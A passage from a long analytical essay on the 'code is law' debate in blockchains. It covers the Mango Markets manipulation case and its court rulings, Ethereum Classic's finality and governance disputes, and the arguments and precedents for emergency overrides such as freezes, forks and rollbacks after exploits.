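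A more serious weakness of the vote is that the victims, who were users with deposits on the platform, could vote only if they also owned MNGO. The DAO's investors were in a similar position in the hard fork poll, which counted only ether. Mango's voters were also under pressure, because Eisenberg still had the money and might have kept all of it if they refused. They probably made the best choice available, but their approval is weak evidence that they thought the trades were legitimate.

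The promise about criminal investigations had little legal force. Token holders can decide not to sue, but the government decides whether to prosecute, and it had not agreed to anything. The promise not to sue lasted only until 25 January 2023, when Mango Labs, a company that had helped develop the platform, sued Eisenberg. According to *A Fractured Framework*, an analysis by the US law firm Akin Gump, the company accused him of fraudulent misrepresentation and of taking property that was not his, and asked the court to cancel the settlement.

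### A "legal trading strategy" before a jury

Eisenberg publicly defended the trades on 15 October, before he was charged. He wrote that he and his team had traded on open markets and had been "using the protocol as designed", even if the developers had not foreseen all the consequences of their settings. He added that it was not illegal to be "smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction". That line comes from a 2018 ruling in which a federal judge in New York cleared the trading firm DRW of manipulating a swap, a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a price.

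He also compared returning the $67 million to the way large crypto exchanges sometimes take back part of the winners' profits when the losers cannot pay. The comparison is not very convincing, because the exchanges apply that rule to all their traders, whereas Eisenberg already had the money and negotiated how much to return.

Police arrested Eisenberg in Puerto Rico on 26 December 2022, about ten weeks after the vote. Prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (using electronic communications to get money by deception). The CFTC and the SEC each filed a civil suit in January 2023. In its announcement, the CFTC (2023) stressed that the ban on deception and manipulation in swaps applies to blockchain platforms as well as registered exchanges.

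The two agencies relied on different laws. The CFTC treated the perpetual futures as swaps, while the SEC treated MNGO itself as a security and therefore had to show that its buyers depended on the efforts of others for their profits. The SEC argued partly that the token's voting rights meant little in practice, because only about five to ten addresses voted on a typical proposal and a few of them, including some belonging to the creators, dominated the results. If that is right, a few holders had much more control over Mango than its description as a decentralised platform suggested.

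The criminal trial in April 2024 lasted about a week. According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*, the defence called the trades a "successful, legal trading strategy" and argued that Eisenberg could not have broken the law, because Mango had allowed them. The prosecutors replied that he clearly knew his conduct was criminal, and that every rise in the price let him steal more. The jury found him guilty on all three counts, and he asked the judge for an acquittal or a new trial.

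### Why the judge overturned the verdict

On 23 May 2025, Subramanian threw out all three convictions because the government had tried the case in the wrong district. He also found a defect in the wire fraud count.

| Count | Was New York the right place? | Further defect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodities fraud | No | None | Conviction vacated |
| Commodities manipulation | No | None | Conviction vacated |
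| Wire fraud | No | No material false statement | Acquittal |

In the United States, the government must generally try a defendant where the crime took place, a requirement known as venue. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, so prosecutors needed a connection to the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan and some counties to the north. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, describes the two they offered. A contractor for AscendEX, one of the exchanges where Eisenberg had bought MNGO, had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation. A Mango user in Poughkeepsie, which is also in the district, had tried to withdraw MNGO and failed because of the false price.

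Neither was enough to establish venue, which depends on where the defendant committed the essential acts of the crime. The contractor's staff had only noticed what Eisenberg did, and the failed withdrawal resulted from it. The ruling on this point would have been the same if he had robbed a conventional exchange from Puerto Rico. But the problem may come up often with platforms like Mango, which have no headquarters and whose users and developers may live anywhere.

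The government can retry Eisenberg on the two counts vacated for improper venue if it does so in a proper district, presumably Puerto Rico. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the Justice Department had to decide whether to do so. The ruling did not end the two civil suits, which Digital Money Box's *Judge overturns fraud convictions in Mango Markets exploit case* reported were still open at the time. Venue is easier to establish in those suits. For example, the CFTC may sue wherever a defendant lives or does business, and its complaint lists one of Eisenberg's addresses as Suffern, New York, which is in the Southern District.

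### A price can mislead without anyone telling a lie

The wire fraud acquittal is the part of the ruling that bears on "code is law". Prosecutors had to prove that Eisenberg obtained the money through a false statement that mattered to the transaction. He had never spoken or written to anyone at Mango before the withdrawals, so they argued that he had made the statement by using the "borrow" function. In their view, borrowing implied a promise to repay, which Eisenberg never intended to keep. They also argued that he had implied his collateral was valuable.

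Subramanian rejected both arguments. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes his finding that there was no evidence that Mango had required borrowers to promise repayment. The platform had no terms of service and no rule against manipulation. It had only a function labeled "borrow", which he thought its makers could just as well have called "access collateral". He also agreed with Eisenberg that the platform had measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had supplied no figure that could be false.

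Eisenberg benefited from the absence of any written terms, whereas the letter that claimed to come from the DAO attacker had relied on a published clause that gave the code priority over every description of it. This defence is fairly fragile for future exploiters, because a platform could weaken it with a few lines requiring users to repay their loans and forbidding them to manipulate prices. Such terms might not bind users who never read them, but a borrower who had accepted them could no longer argue that the platform had never asked for a promise.

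Manipulation is a different offence, and it doesn't depend on what the trader told or promised the lender. The statute the CFTC quotes prohibits manipulating the price of "any swap, or of any commodity in interstate commerce". A court must decide whether the trader deliberately produced an artificial price, meaning one that did not come from ordinary supply and demand. Every purchase Eisenberg made on the three exchanges was real, in that he paid for the tokens and received them. The price was still artificial if he bought them only to raise it, and his messages from 5 October suggest that he did.

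The judge described the government's evidence of manipulation as "a conventional tale". He also rejected Eisenberg's argument that the law gave him no fair notice because a trader could not have known in advance that the rules on manipulation covered a platform like Mango. The two commodities convictions would apparently have survived if the trial had taken place in the right district.

*Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains why Mango's code did not help Eisenberg more. A platform's functions can be relevant to whether conduct there is fraudulent, because they shape what users expect of each other. But Eisenberg raised the price of MNGO on other exchanges, and the court judged those purchases by their effect on the wider market. People trading MNGO on those exchanges had not agreed to Mango's code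 and may never have heard of its lending formula. Even if every Mango user had accepted the code as the whole agreement, that would not have covered these traders.

This seriously limits "code is law" for any mechanism that relies on an oracle. The DAO attacker did everything inside one contract, so the claim that participants had agreed to its rules at least covered the whole exploit. An exploit that distorts an outside price necessarily affects a market with its own rules.

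### The government's appeal

An acquittal normally ends a criminal case, but prosecutors may appeal when a judge acquits someone a jury has already convicted, because a successful appeal can restore the verdict without a second trial. The prosecutors in Eisenberg's case filed their brief on 22 December 2025 with the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The appeal was still pending in early 2026.

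DL News reports that the prosecutors accuse Subramanian of having "ignored critical evidence". They argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also point to Mango's user guide, which the jury had seen. According to the guide, borrowers had to pay interest and keep their "Health Ratio", a measure of how well an account's assets covered its debts, above 0% until they repaid the loan. The prosecutors also note that courts regularly uphold fraud convictions that rest on promises outside any written contract.

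The user guide is probably the prosecutors' strongest evidence of a promise to repay. A judge who overturns a guilty verdict has to read the evidence as favourably to the prosecution as possible, so the prosecutors need only show that a reasonable jury could have found such a promise. The CFTC also alleged in 2023 that Mango's borrowers had to "deposit or trade for the borrowed asset".

The guide can also be read in a way that fits the reasoning Eisenberg had persuaded the judge to accept. Lending programs of this type rely on collateral rather than promises, so the guide may only have described what the software would do to a borrower who fell behind. A borrower who gives up good collateral and keeps the loan has arguably deceived nobody. But Eisenberg's collateral was worth something only while he kept the price up, and he knew this when he took the loan.

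The prosecutors also object to treating Mango's software as special. They compare it to the programs that banks use to approve loans, and point out that people could change or pause Mango, as they did after the exploit. This is a good answer to the suggestion that nobody can defraud a machine, since there were people behind the program and other people's money inside it. But the comparison with a bank ignores the main difficulty in the case. Someone who cheats a bank's program usually enters a false income or name. Eisenberg changed the market prices that Mango used. He entered nothing false into Mango itself, though according to the CFTC he gave a false name to one of the outside exchanges.

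The wire fraud count failed both on whether "borrow" was a promise and on venue, so prosecutors would have to win both points on appeal to restore the conviction. If they won only on the promise, they might be able to bring the charge again in another district.

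## The case for treating the code's result as final

Eisenberg said his trades were legal because he used Mango as designed. People can want the code's result to be final without agreeing with him, because that position has a strict and a modest version. On the strict view, any move the code permits is legitimate, so nobody should reverse it or punish the person who made it. On the modest view, nobody should alter the ledger to undo a result, but courts may still pursue the person responsible. Someone who holds the modest view could oppose the Ethereum hard fork and still approve of Eisenberg's arrest. The letter in the DAO attacker's name relied on the strict view.

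Supporters of the old chain wrote Ethereum Classic's Declaration of Independence after the 2016 split. It is the best-known statement of the position and has elements of both views. Its main rule is that "transactions or ledger history cannot for any reason be reversed or modified", which leaves courts free to pursue a thief. But the supporters also asked "who is to say what is right and wrong?" in a global community with many different laws and customs, and that objection applies to punishment as much as to a fork. They admitted that rescuing The DAO's investors had "felt right" at first glance.

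### Szabo on trusted third parties

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, had already supplied much of the theory. His *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001) recommends replacing the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". If a system depends on a trusted third party, its users are vulnerable to that party, and the designer has left a problem unsolved.

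Szabo's main example is the certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. The security software cost users a few dollars, while a certificate cost several hundred. Anyone who wanted to run a secure website had to buy a certificate, so the companies that sold them could decide who took part. *The God Protocols* (Szabo, 1997) had described the ideal third party as a deity who is on everybody's side and never reveals a secret, but actual third parties are people, who can take sides and reveal secrets.

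Szabo also thought that designers should sometimes leave a small flaw alone if the only remedy is a new authority. SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, has a gap that could let an impostor intercept a user's first connection. The web's security system closed the same gap by requiring certificates, which he estimated cost billions of dollars. He knew of no case of anyone using the gap to spy on an SSH user. By the same reasoning, a blockchain might do better to tolerate an occasional exploit than to appoint someone to reverse it. But this reasoning holds only if exploits are rare or cause small losses, and they have been frequent and expensive. Elem and Talmon counted about $9.6 billion in losses.

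He accepted that no protocol is completely free of trusted parties, and he wrote in *Smart Contracts* that good design can reduce the need for courts and police but not eliminate it. That puts him closer to the modest view than many people who cite him.

### Did the losers agree to the rules?

The argument from consent is that everyone could read the code before paying in and nobody had to take part, so the losers accepted the risk. If they had knowingly accepted it, they would have little to complain about when they lost, which would support treating the code's result as final.

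Few of The DAO's investors could have found a flaw that experienced reviewers missed. Crafa (2022), in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi*, observes that when large sums are at stake, no one is really willing to treat a security error as part of the contract they signed. That alone doesn't refute the argument from consent, since gamblers also dislike losing. But gamblers know what they are betting on, whereas The DAO's investors didn't know that their money depended on the order of two steps in a function. The argument is more convincing for a trading firm that employs people to check contracts, though the firm's consent doesn't cover outsiders like those in the Mango case.

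The argument also creates a problem for opponents of the hard fork, because nothing in Ethereum's code stopped its operators from installing new software. The promise that they would not interfere was in the project's public description, which the Declaration quotes as saying that applications would run "without any chance of fraud, censorship, or third-party interference". The DAO's own terms told investors to ignore descriptions of this kind and look only at the code. Holding The DAO's investors to the code and Ethereum's operators to the description is inconsistent. A defender can say that people built businesses on Ethereum because of that promise, which is a good reason to keep it. But this means that expectations matter as well as code, including the expectations of The DAO's investors.

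### Nobody important enough to rescue

The Declaration presents equal treatment partly as a matter of fungibility, meaning that every unit of a currency is as good as any other. It complains that after the fork, the alleged attacker's ether was no longer as good as anyone else's. It also describes the fork as a bailout. The DAO was large and had well-known supporters, and a small fund with unknown investors would probably not have got a hard fork. Rescues are still uncommon, and nobody used an emergency power in most of the incidents where Elem and Talmon thought one could have helped.

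Some current defenders make the same complaint about newer rescues. At Ethereum Classic's community call of 15 May 2026, a trader who uses the name Lunar Warden criticised several large lending platforms for organising a joint bailout after an exploit of about $300 million linked to North Korea. He thought the platforms were becoming a de facto government.

A rule against all rescues treats victims alike, but it favors people who can find flaws, and everyone else bears the losses. On the old chain, The DAO's investors recovered money mainly because the Robin Hood group had the skill to use the flaw first. The neutral ledger also didn't make all coins equally usable, because it could not stop the exchange Poloniex from freezing most of the coins the group sent there.

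### Officials to lobby or fear

If nobody can reverse a result, people don't have to guess which officials will take an interest in it, or spend money to influence them. The Carbonvote poll of 2016 is good evidence that reversible results create these problems. The Declaration accuses Ethereum's leaders of calling the poll unofficial and then changing their position the day before they decided to fork. Holders voted with only about 4.5 million of the 82 million ether, or 5.5%, and a quarter of the ether in favour came from a single address. To predict the outcome, someone would have needed to know what a few large holders and developers intended.

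Finality lets users predict that the result will stand, but not what it will be. An investor in The DAO could know that the code would run without knowing that it would pay the same person repeatedly. For most users, a flaw in the code is at least as hard to foresee as a decision by the developers.

Resistance to censorship is a stronger argument, because the power to take back stolen coins could also be used to take coins from honest owners. The failed soft fork of 2016 relied on a list of blocked accounts, and a government could have demanded additions to it. On the May 2026 call, the host, Istora Mandiri, cited a monitoring website as reporting that roughly a third of Ethereum's validators were leaving out transactions under US sanctions.

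This has had little practical effect so far. If the other two-thirds accept such a transaction, it waits about 18 seconds on average instead of 12. The validators didn't need a hard fork to exclude these transactions, since each can choose what goes into its own blocks, so a community that promises never to fork is still exposed to this kind of pressure. The promise does make it harder to ask for an outright seizure, which could matter a lot to someone whose government confiscates savings. It also protects exploiters, as it did the DAO attacker on Ethereum Classic.

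Even if these arguments about equal treatment, predictability and censorship fully succeed, they support only the modest view. They are objections to giving anyone power over the ledger, and a court can order a thief to repay without that power.

### Protection written in beforehand

Defenders of finality usually say that users should be protected before a loss happens. They recommend audits, in which experts check the code, and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Insurance and limits on deposits can reduce the harm if both fail. The two leading cases give some idea of how much these measures would have helped.

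| Safeguard | The DAO | Mango Markets |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Many reviewers missed the flaw | The code had no error, but an auditor might have questioned the borrowing limits |
| Formal verification | Could have exposed the flaw if someone had specified that a split pays each holder once | Could have confirmed that the lending formula worked as written |
| Insurance | Would have had to cover $40 million to $60 million | Mango had set aside more than $70 million in 2021, and lost over $100 million |
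| Limits on deposits or positions | Would have capped the loss | Would probably have made the exploit unprofitable |
| Delay before withdrawal | Kept the ether in place for about a month | Would have allowed time to notice the false price |

Limits and delays look best because they work even when nobody has foreseen the exploit. But they make a platform less useful, which gives operators who want it to grow a reason to relax them. Formal verification is weaker than it sounds because a proof can't cover a requirement that nobody thought to write down.

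Makers can also write exceptions into the code. Szabo gives the example of a car bought on credit, whose digital key stops working if the buyer stops paying. He wanted the program to allow for hardship and for safety, so that it would not disable the car at 75 miles an hour on a freeway. Crafa describes a programming language, Stipula, in which the parties can name an authority when they make the contract. In one example, a customer pays in advance to try a digital product and promises not to publish the results of the trial. Because the program cannot detect a breach of that promise, the authority does so, and may end the trial and send the money to whichever side deserves it. The authority receives 10% of the price as a fee.

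Such a decision isn't an external override, because the contract's own rules provide for it. But the authority is a trusted third party in Szabo's sense, and the parties may try to influence it. A defender of finality who accepts this arrangement no longer argues that code should replace human judgment, only that people should agree in advance on who will judge and how much money that person can move.

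### What Ethereum Classic changed

Ethereum Classic has never used a fork to take coins from one account and give them to another, but it has changed its rules many times. The first change came in October 2016, three months after the split, when it raised the price of some operations that attackers were using to clog the network. According to CoinDesk, Emin Gün Sirer, the critic of The DAO, objected that this hard fork would compromise Ethereum Classic's immutability by the project's own reasoning. Carlo Vicari, the project's community manager, replied that the chain would stop working without the update.

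The Declaration permits forks that fix flaws in the protocol or upgrade the technology, but not forks that alter the ledger. This distinction is reasonable and resembles the one between a new law and a law that punishes past conduct, but it is less clear than it looks. An upgrade that makes an operation more expensive may break an old contract that relied on the lower price, even though its users were told that it would run exactly as programmed.

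The change to the money supply is harder to defend as a technical upgrade. Under the original rules, miners would receive 5 new coins per block indefinitely. In December 2017, Ethereum Classic began cutting this reward by 20% every five million blocks and capped the total at 210.7 million coins. No balance changed, but the cap favoured people who already owned coins over future miners. The title of the improvement proposal for this change includes the words "Final Modification". By 17 April 2026, participants in that day's community call considered the fixed supply non-negotiable, even though their community had introduced it 17 months after the split.

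Attackers then rewrote the ledger itself. On a chain with miners, the software follows whichever version of history has the most computing work behind it. Someone with more than half of the computing power can use this to spend the same coins twice:

1. The attacker sends coins to an exchange, trades them for another currency and withdraws it.
2. Meanwhile, the attacker secretly mines a rival set of blocks in which the coins went to another of the attacker's own accounts.
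3. Once the rival version has more work behind it, the attacker publishes it. Other computers switch to it, and the payment to the exchange disappears.

Attackers double-spent about $1.1 million worth of coins on Ethereum Classic in January 2019. Two more attacks in August 2020 cost exchanges about $5.6 million and $1.7 million. Ethereum Classic was easy to attack because it used the same mining method as Ethereum but had far fewer machines, so a small fraction of Ethereum's miners could overpower it.

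These attacks are a serious problem for the strict view. The software follows the version with the most work, and the attackers complied with that rule. If every permitted move is legitimate, they were entitled to the money. Ethereum Classic's developers disagreed. They changed the mining method in November 2020 and added a feature called MESS, which made computers less likely to accept a long rival history that appeared late. They did not use a fork to compensate the exchanges, so their response fits the modest view fairly well.

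Calling Ethereum Classic "immutable" can therefore mean only that its users refuse to make special rules to edit the ledger. It has not meant that the rules stay the same or that a recorded payment is safe. Ethereum Classic's protection against rewriting is arguably weaker than the finality of today's Ethereum. MESS is now switched off, although the developer Diego López León said on Ethereum Classic's community call of 26 June 2026 that he had kept the code in his new version of the software because some people were still comfortable having it there.

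### The treasury dispute of 2026

Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in September 2022. *Prices of Ethereum's original coin soar as crypto miners flock to ETC* (Hetzner, 2022) reported that miners were already moving to Ethereum Classic, the old chain, that July. Ethereum Classic is now the largest chain with miners that runs Ethereum-style smart contracts, and an attacker can no longer borrow machines from a much bigger network with the same mining method. But the project is still small, with about 515 computers running its software in November 2026. Its transactions would have to grow about fiftyfold to fill its blocks.

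It also lacks money for development. The ETC Cooperative, which pays for much of this work, had less than a year of funding left according to the community call of 3 April 2026. A proposal called Olympia was meant to provide a permanent source. It would send part of each transaction fee to a treasury contract, with a voting system to govern the spending (Mercer, *Olympia Upgrade*, 2025).

Olympia would not reverse any transaction, but its opponents argue, according to Ethereum Classic's *The ETC Fee Market Debate* (2025), that it would change the rules in the founding documents, end the protocol's neutrality and make the network easier to capture. The Declaration had called for funding project by project, through open crowdfunding. The community had already rejected one treasury proposal when *Arguing against the proposed protocol-layer treasury for Ethereum Classic* (2021) opposed a later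 one, largely on the same grounds.

Istora Mandiri, who opposes Olympia, described the dispute at the May 2026 call. A Cooperative board member who co-wrote the proposal had indicated that the Cooperative might close in response to a petition against the plan. That week two large mining pools, F2Pool and 2Miners, signed the petition, joining a third, Antpool. Together the three had about 80% of the network's computing power, and signatories promised not to mine any version with the treasury. Istora called this "game over" for a majority fork. This account comes from only one side, because the people who wrote the proposal were not taking part in the calls.

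The dispute over Olympia weakens the claim that there is nobody to lobby when the code's result is final. Olympia's opponents won by getting the support of three companies, which could also rewrite recent blocks if they worked together and their miners stayed with them. The founders had promised to resist the "tyranny of the majority", yet a majority of computing power seems to have decided the outcome. That majority was protecting an existing rule, which is easier to justify than imposing a new one, and supporters of the treasury can still start their own chain.

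Even the opponents disagree about how much should stay fixed. Lunar Warden would allow little beyond repairs, because he thinks finality is the chain's only advantage over Ethereum. López León thinks it is too early to freeze software this complex. Istora accepts repairs and neutral additions but is wary of changes that favour one group over another, as the 2017 supply cap might have done.

In April, one of Olympia's websites was still counting down to a launch in January 2027. At the community call of 12 June 2026, participants complained that control over the project's code repositories was unclear and centralised. Changes to the project's main website need two approvals, and the maintainers were deadlocked over Olympia.

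## The case for override by the people who run the system

The case for override starts from the fact that a ledger entry gives someone money only because many people run software that treats the entry as valid, and any of them can install different software. For example, three mining pools stopped Ethereum Classic's treasury by promising not to run the software that contained it. On this view, the final authority is the agreement of the people who run the software, and the code applies only as long as they choose to run it. If nearly all of them think an entry records a plain theft, they may correct it.

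Six days after the 2016 fork, Buterin wrote that the Ethereum Foundation had "committed to support the community consensus". The Foundation judged that consensus by the Carbonvote poll and by which chain applications and other services were adopting. He also accepted that others could use Ethereum's code to run separate blockchains, and said the Foundation had never opposed this. The majority could therefore correct the ledger without preventing objectors from keeping the old one.

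This argument has much the same gap as the strict view of "code is law". Operators' ability to move the ether back doesn't give them the right to do it, just as The DAO's code letting the attacker take the ether didn't make it the attacker's property. Supporters must also argue that the transaction was so clearly a theft that no honest owner loses by its reversal, and that people who disagree can leave without losing much. Both claims are easier to defend for some interventions than for others.

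### From a pause to a forced transfer

The mildest tool is a pause function, which stops a contract, or one part of it, from accepting transactions. Elem and Talmon describe a switch at the lending platform Liqwid that needs only one signature and should stop the market within 5 to 15 minutes of an oracle failure. A pause can protect only the funds that remain when it takes effect. When attackers used compromised wallets to take about $50 million from the lender Radiant Capital in October 2024, its council needed almost two hours to pause the contracts on every chain.

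An upgrade key lets its holders replace a contract's code, and so change the balances the contract records. After the Balancer exploit of November 2025, the keyholders of StakeWise, which issues tokens backed by staked ether, destroyed the exploiter's tokens and issued new ones, recovering $20.7 million. They could do this only because StakeWise had created the tokens, and they could not have recovered ordinary ether this way.

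A security council is a committee that holds an upgrade key jointly. The one at Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has 12 members, and nine must sign. In April 2026 an exploiter took about $292 million from the staking platform Kelp DAO and left some of the ether on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council froze it, in three steps that had to succeed or fail together:

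1. The council upgraded the Inbox, a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, by adding a function that could send a message in anyone's name.
2. It used the function to send a transfer in the exploiter's name, moving 30,766 ether to an address that only Arbitrum's governance could unlock.
3. It restored the original contract.

Validators can also refuse to process an exploiter's transactions, but the number who have to refuse depends on the chain. On Ethereum, a third of them can only delay a transaction slightly. On the Sui blockchain, every transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the staked coins, so about a third can block it permanently. Sui's validators froze two accounts this way in May 2025, after an exploit of the trading platform Cetus. Validators can also halt a whole chain, but this locks out everyone, including users who had nothing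 to do with the exploit. BNB Chain's validators did this in October 2022 after a $570 million exploit.

The strongest tool is a forced state change, which moves coins without their holder's signature. Sui used a narrow version. According to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025), the upgrade let a chosen address act as each of the two hacker accounts for only one transaction, which the developers would specify and publish beforehand. The money went to a wallet that required any four of its six keys to move funds. Cetus, the Foundation and the auditor OtterSec held two keys each.

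Polygon, another network connected to Ethereum, has a fork called Salvador with a different design. According to EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026), the fork would disable the keys of five accounts and install a program at each one. Anyone could then trigger the recovery, but the funds could go only to destinations fixed in advance. Polygon Labs is aiming for a rollout on 10 December 2026.

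Cronos, a blockchain launched by the exchange Crypto.com, used a much blunter method. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) reports that its validators discarded 11,000 blocks, nearly two hours of history, after an exploit on 30 August 2026. Unlike the 2016 fork, this was a real rollback, and it also cancelled bystanders' transactions. The discarded blocks had been final, which on Cronos means that validators with more than two-thirds of the stake had approved them. Finality prevented a minority of validators from reversing the blocks, but most validators could still agree to do so.

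### What a fast key is worth

Elem and Talmon express the choice among these tools as a formula. For a single type of exploit, it comes to:

expected cost = C + p × (t × d + b)

Here *C* is the value a system loses because users know that someone holds emergency powers, *p* is the chance of an exploit, *t* is the time needed to contain it, *d* is the damage per minute, and *b* is the disruption to other users. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an exploit that drains $1 million a minute. The expected loss is $3 million if keyholders contain it in 30 minutes, and $7.5 million if a council takes 75 minutes, about the middle of the range Elem and Talmon found for such bodies. If the disruption is the same, the council is the better choice only if users' additional trust in it is worth more than $4.5 million.

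The formula is less useful for an exploit that finishes in one transaction, because nobody can act in time. Any benefit has to come from recovering the money later, which the formula leaves out. *C* is also very hard to measure. Elem and Talmon estimate it partly by running sentiment software on 271 posts about interventions, which scored an average of 0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1. They take this as a sign that communities tend to accept emergency action, but a score so close to zero looks more like indifference.

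Their data on results need similar care. Keyholders had a containment success rate of 38% across 38 cases, councils 54% across nine, and votes 88% across five. Votes look best mainly because they usually came after someone else had frozen the money. Still, the figures suggest a sensible division of labour, in which a small group freezes the money quickly and a larger group takes more time to decide where it goes.

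### Interventions and refusals since 2017

The table gives the amount that operators could have recovered or did act on, with the total loss where it was much larger.

| Case | Sum | Who decided | Agreement needed | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity wallets, Ethereum, 2017–18 | About 514,000 ether | Developers and users | No formal threshold | Five months to a formal proposal | Rejected |
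| Bybit, Ethereum, February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Developers and users | No formal threshold | None | Ledger left alone |
| Cetus, Sui, May 2025 | $162 million of $223 million | Validators | Votes from over half the stake, with more for than against | 7 days | Recovered |
| Balancer, Berachain, November 2025 | About $13 million | Validators | About a third of the stake to halt | Hours to halt | Holder returned the money |
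| Balancer, Gnosis Chain, December 2025 | $9.4 million | Community, then validators | Governance approval and adoption of a fork | About 30 days | Recovered |
| Kelp DAO, Arbitrum, April 2026 | $71 million of $292 million | Security council | 9 of 12 members | 1 to 3 days | Frozen, with release left to governance |
| Tectonic, Cronos, August 2026 | About $75 million | Validators | Over two-thirds of the stake | About a day | Rolled back, but $6 million had left |
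| Neutron, Cosmos Hub, 2026 | 1.73 million ATOM | Validators | Over two-thirds of the stake | About a day | Moved to a wallet run by validator companies |
| Binance, Arbitrum, October 2026 | About $30 million | Council, then token holders | 9 of 12 to freeze, at least 150 million votes to release | 4 hours to freeze, about 49 days to release | Frozen, with the vote past its minimum |

Both refusals happened on Ethereum. The Parity case began in November 2017, when a user took control of a contract that hundreds of wallets relied on and deleted it. This locked the ether in those wallets, but nobody stole it. A proposal, EIP-999, would have restored the deleted code. Nobody else claimed the ether, yet holders of 55% of the ether in an informal poll in April 2018 voted against the proposal, and the developers never adopted it. Many opponents feared another split or a stream of similar requests.

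Bybit, a crypto exchange, lost its ether to North Korean hackers. Some prominent traders called for a rollback, but Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's developers, explained that the 2016 method would not work because Bybit's ether, unlike The DAO's, could move immediately. Undoing its movements would have affected the many other people and applications it had passed through.

### Why some chains intervene

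People are more likely to use emergency powers when the loss is large. In Elem and Talmon's data, incidents with an intervention account for $7.51 billion in losses, or about $58 million each, compared with roughly $4 million each where nobody intervened. This may be partly because large platforms are more likely to have a pause function.

Size doesn't explain the chain-level decisions in the table, though, because Gnosis Chain forked when $9.4 million was at stake and Ethereum did nothing when $1.5 billion was. The Binance theft allows a better comparison, since the thief, the night and one of the currencies were the same. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Arbitrum's council took 8,426 ether from the attacker's wallet about four hours after the theft began. The attacker kept more than 420,000 ether, worth nearly $1 billion at the time and presumably held mostly on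 Ethereum itself, because nobody had a practical way to take it.

How easily a chain can be halted or forked depends partly on how many validators it has, but more on how many separate people control them. White notes in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that Cronos has relatively few validators and that Crypto.com controls many of them, which made the halt fairly easy. Sui has a little over a hundred validators. Ethereum has hundreds of thousands, run by people who mostly don't know each other. Gnosis Chain has more than 100,000 and still managed a fork. It could spend 30 days on the fork because the money was already frozen.

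Whether the money is still within reach is probably the best single predictor. Every recovery in the table involved coins that had stayed on the chain, and the chain's operators usually couldn't recover coins that had left. CryptoRank reports that about $61 million of the Cetus money crossed to Ethereum before Sui's validators acted. The $6 million that escaped from Cronos also went to Ethereum. Exploiters seem to know which chains won't intervene, and will pay to move money there. After the Binance theft, the attacker took a 12% loss to escape a possible override, swapping $325 million in dollar tokens, which their issuers could freeze, for ether worth about $285 million.

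However, funds can be within reach of an override and still not be recovered. The Parity ether could not move at all, yet it was never restored to its owners. Bitcoin's users have never changed the rules to reverse a theft. *Allow recovery of MtGox stolen funds (79,956 BTC)* proposes doing so for coins stolen from the exchange Mt. Gox. It notes that the coins sit at one known address and that a Japanese court process for paying the victims already exists. It also argues that the exception could not extend to any other address without a separate change. This is true but not very reassuring, because the next group of victims could propose that change and cite Mt. Gox.

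The effect of connections on who gets help is harder to judge. Parity was very well connected, since one of its founders had also co-founded Ethereum, but it still failed to get an override. On smaller chains, the victims who got help tended to be important to the operators. Cetus was one of the main trading platforms on Sui and also received a loan from the Sui Foundation. The table may well understate this effect, because it omits small victims whom nobody considered helping.

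### Whose agreement counts

An attack on the blockchain Neutron in 2026 raises a problem for the whole position. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that an attacker spent $20,200 on voting tokens, enough to pass a vote that gave them control of two applications holding $9.5 million. Validators of the Cosmos Hub, a related chain, then halted the Hub for about 24 hours and moved the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's currency, to a wallet controlled by a group of validator companies.

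If final authority belongs to whoever wins a vote under the system's own rules, the attacker had it. People can exploit a voting procedure like any other transparent mechanism. Defenders of social consensus therefore have to mean something less formal than a vote, namely what the people who run and use a system would accept on reflection. Nobody can buy that kind of consensus for $20,200, but it is difficult to measure, and people with influence can easily claim to speak for it.

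Sui made a serious attempt to measure support for the transfer. The Foundation excluded its own stake from the vote, and holders who disagreed with their validator could move their coins to another one. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and The Defiant reports that less than 1% voted no. But the formal rules required much less support than that. Just over half the stake had to vote, with more votes for than against, so slightly more than a quarter of the stake could have approved the transfer. The vote also closed after two days instead of the planned seven, which gave holders little time to switch validators.

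The validators had frozen the accounts before they voted, so the choice was between returning the money and leaving it frozen, and few people would choose to leave it frozen. A vote on whether validators should be able to freeze accounts at all might have been closer.

Arbitrum's second vote has a similar bias. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes Binance's request for the return of the frozen ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's voting token. The request needs one week of discussion, a week-long preliminary poll, a two-week vote and about 18 days of waiting and confirmation. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) put support at 160.6 million ARB in early December, against a minimum of 150 million. If too few people had voted, the money would have stayed frozen, even if nobody supported keeping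 it frozen. The freeze also kept a thief from becoming a major voter, since the stolen ARB came to almost half the minimum.

### Rescues for insiders

Critics of override complain that insiders use it to rescue other insiders. Cronos is the clearest example, because a company closely linked to the chain controlled many of the validators that erased everyone's transactions. White reports that some critics objected to halting a chain for nearly a day over an exploit of somebody else's application.

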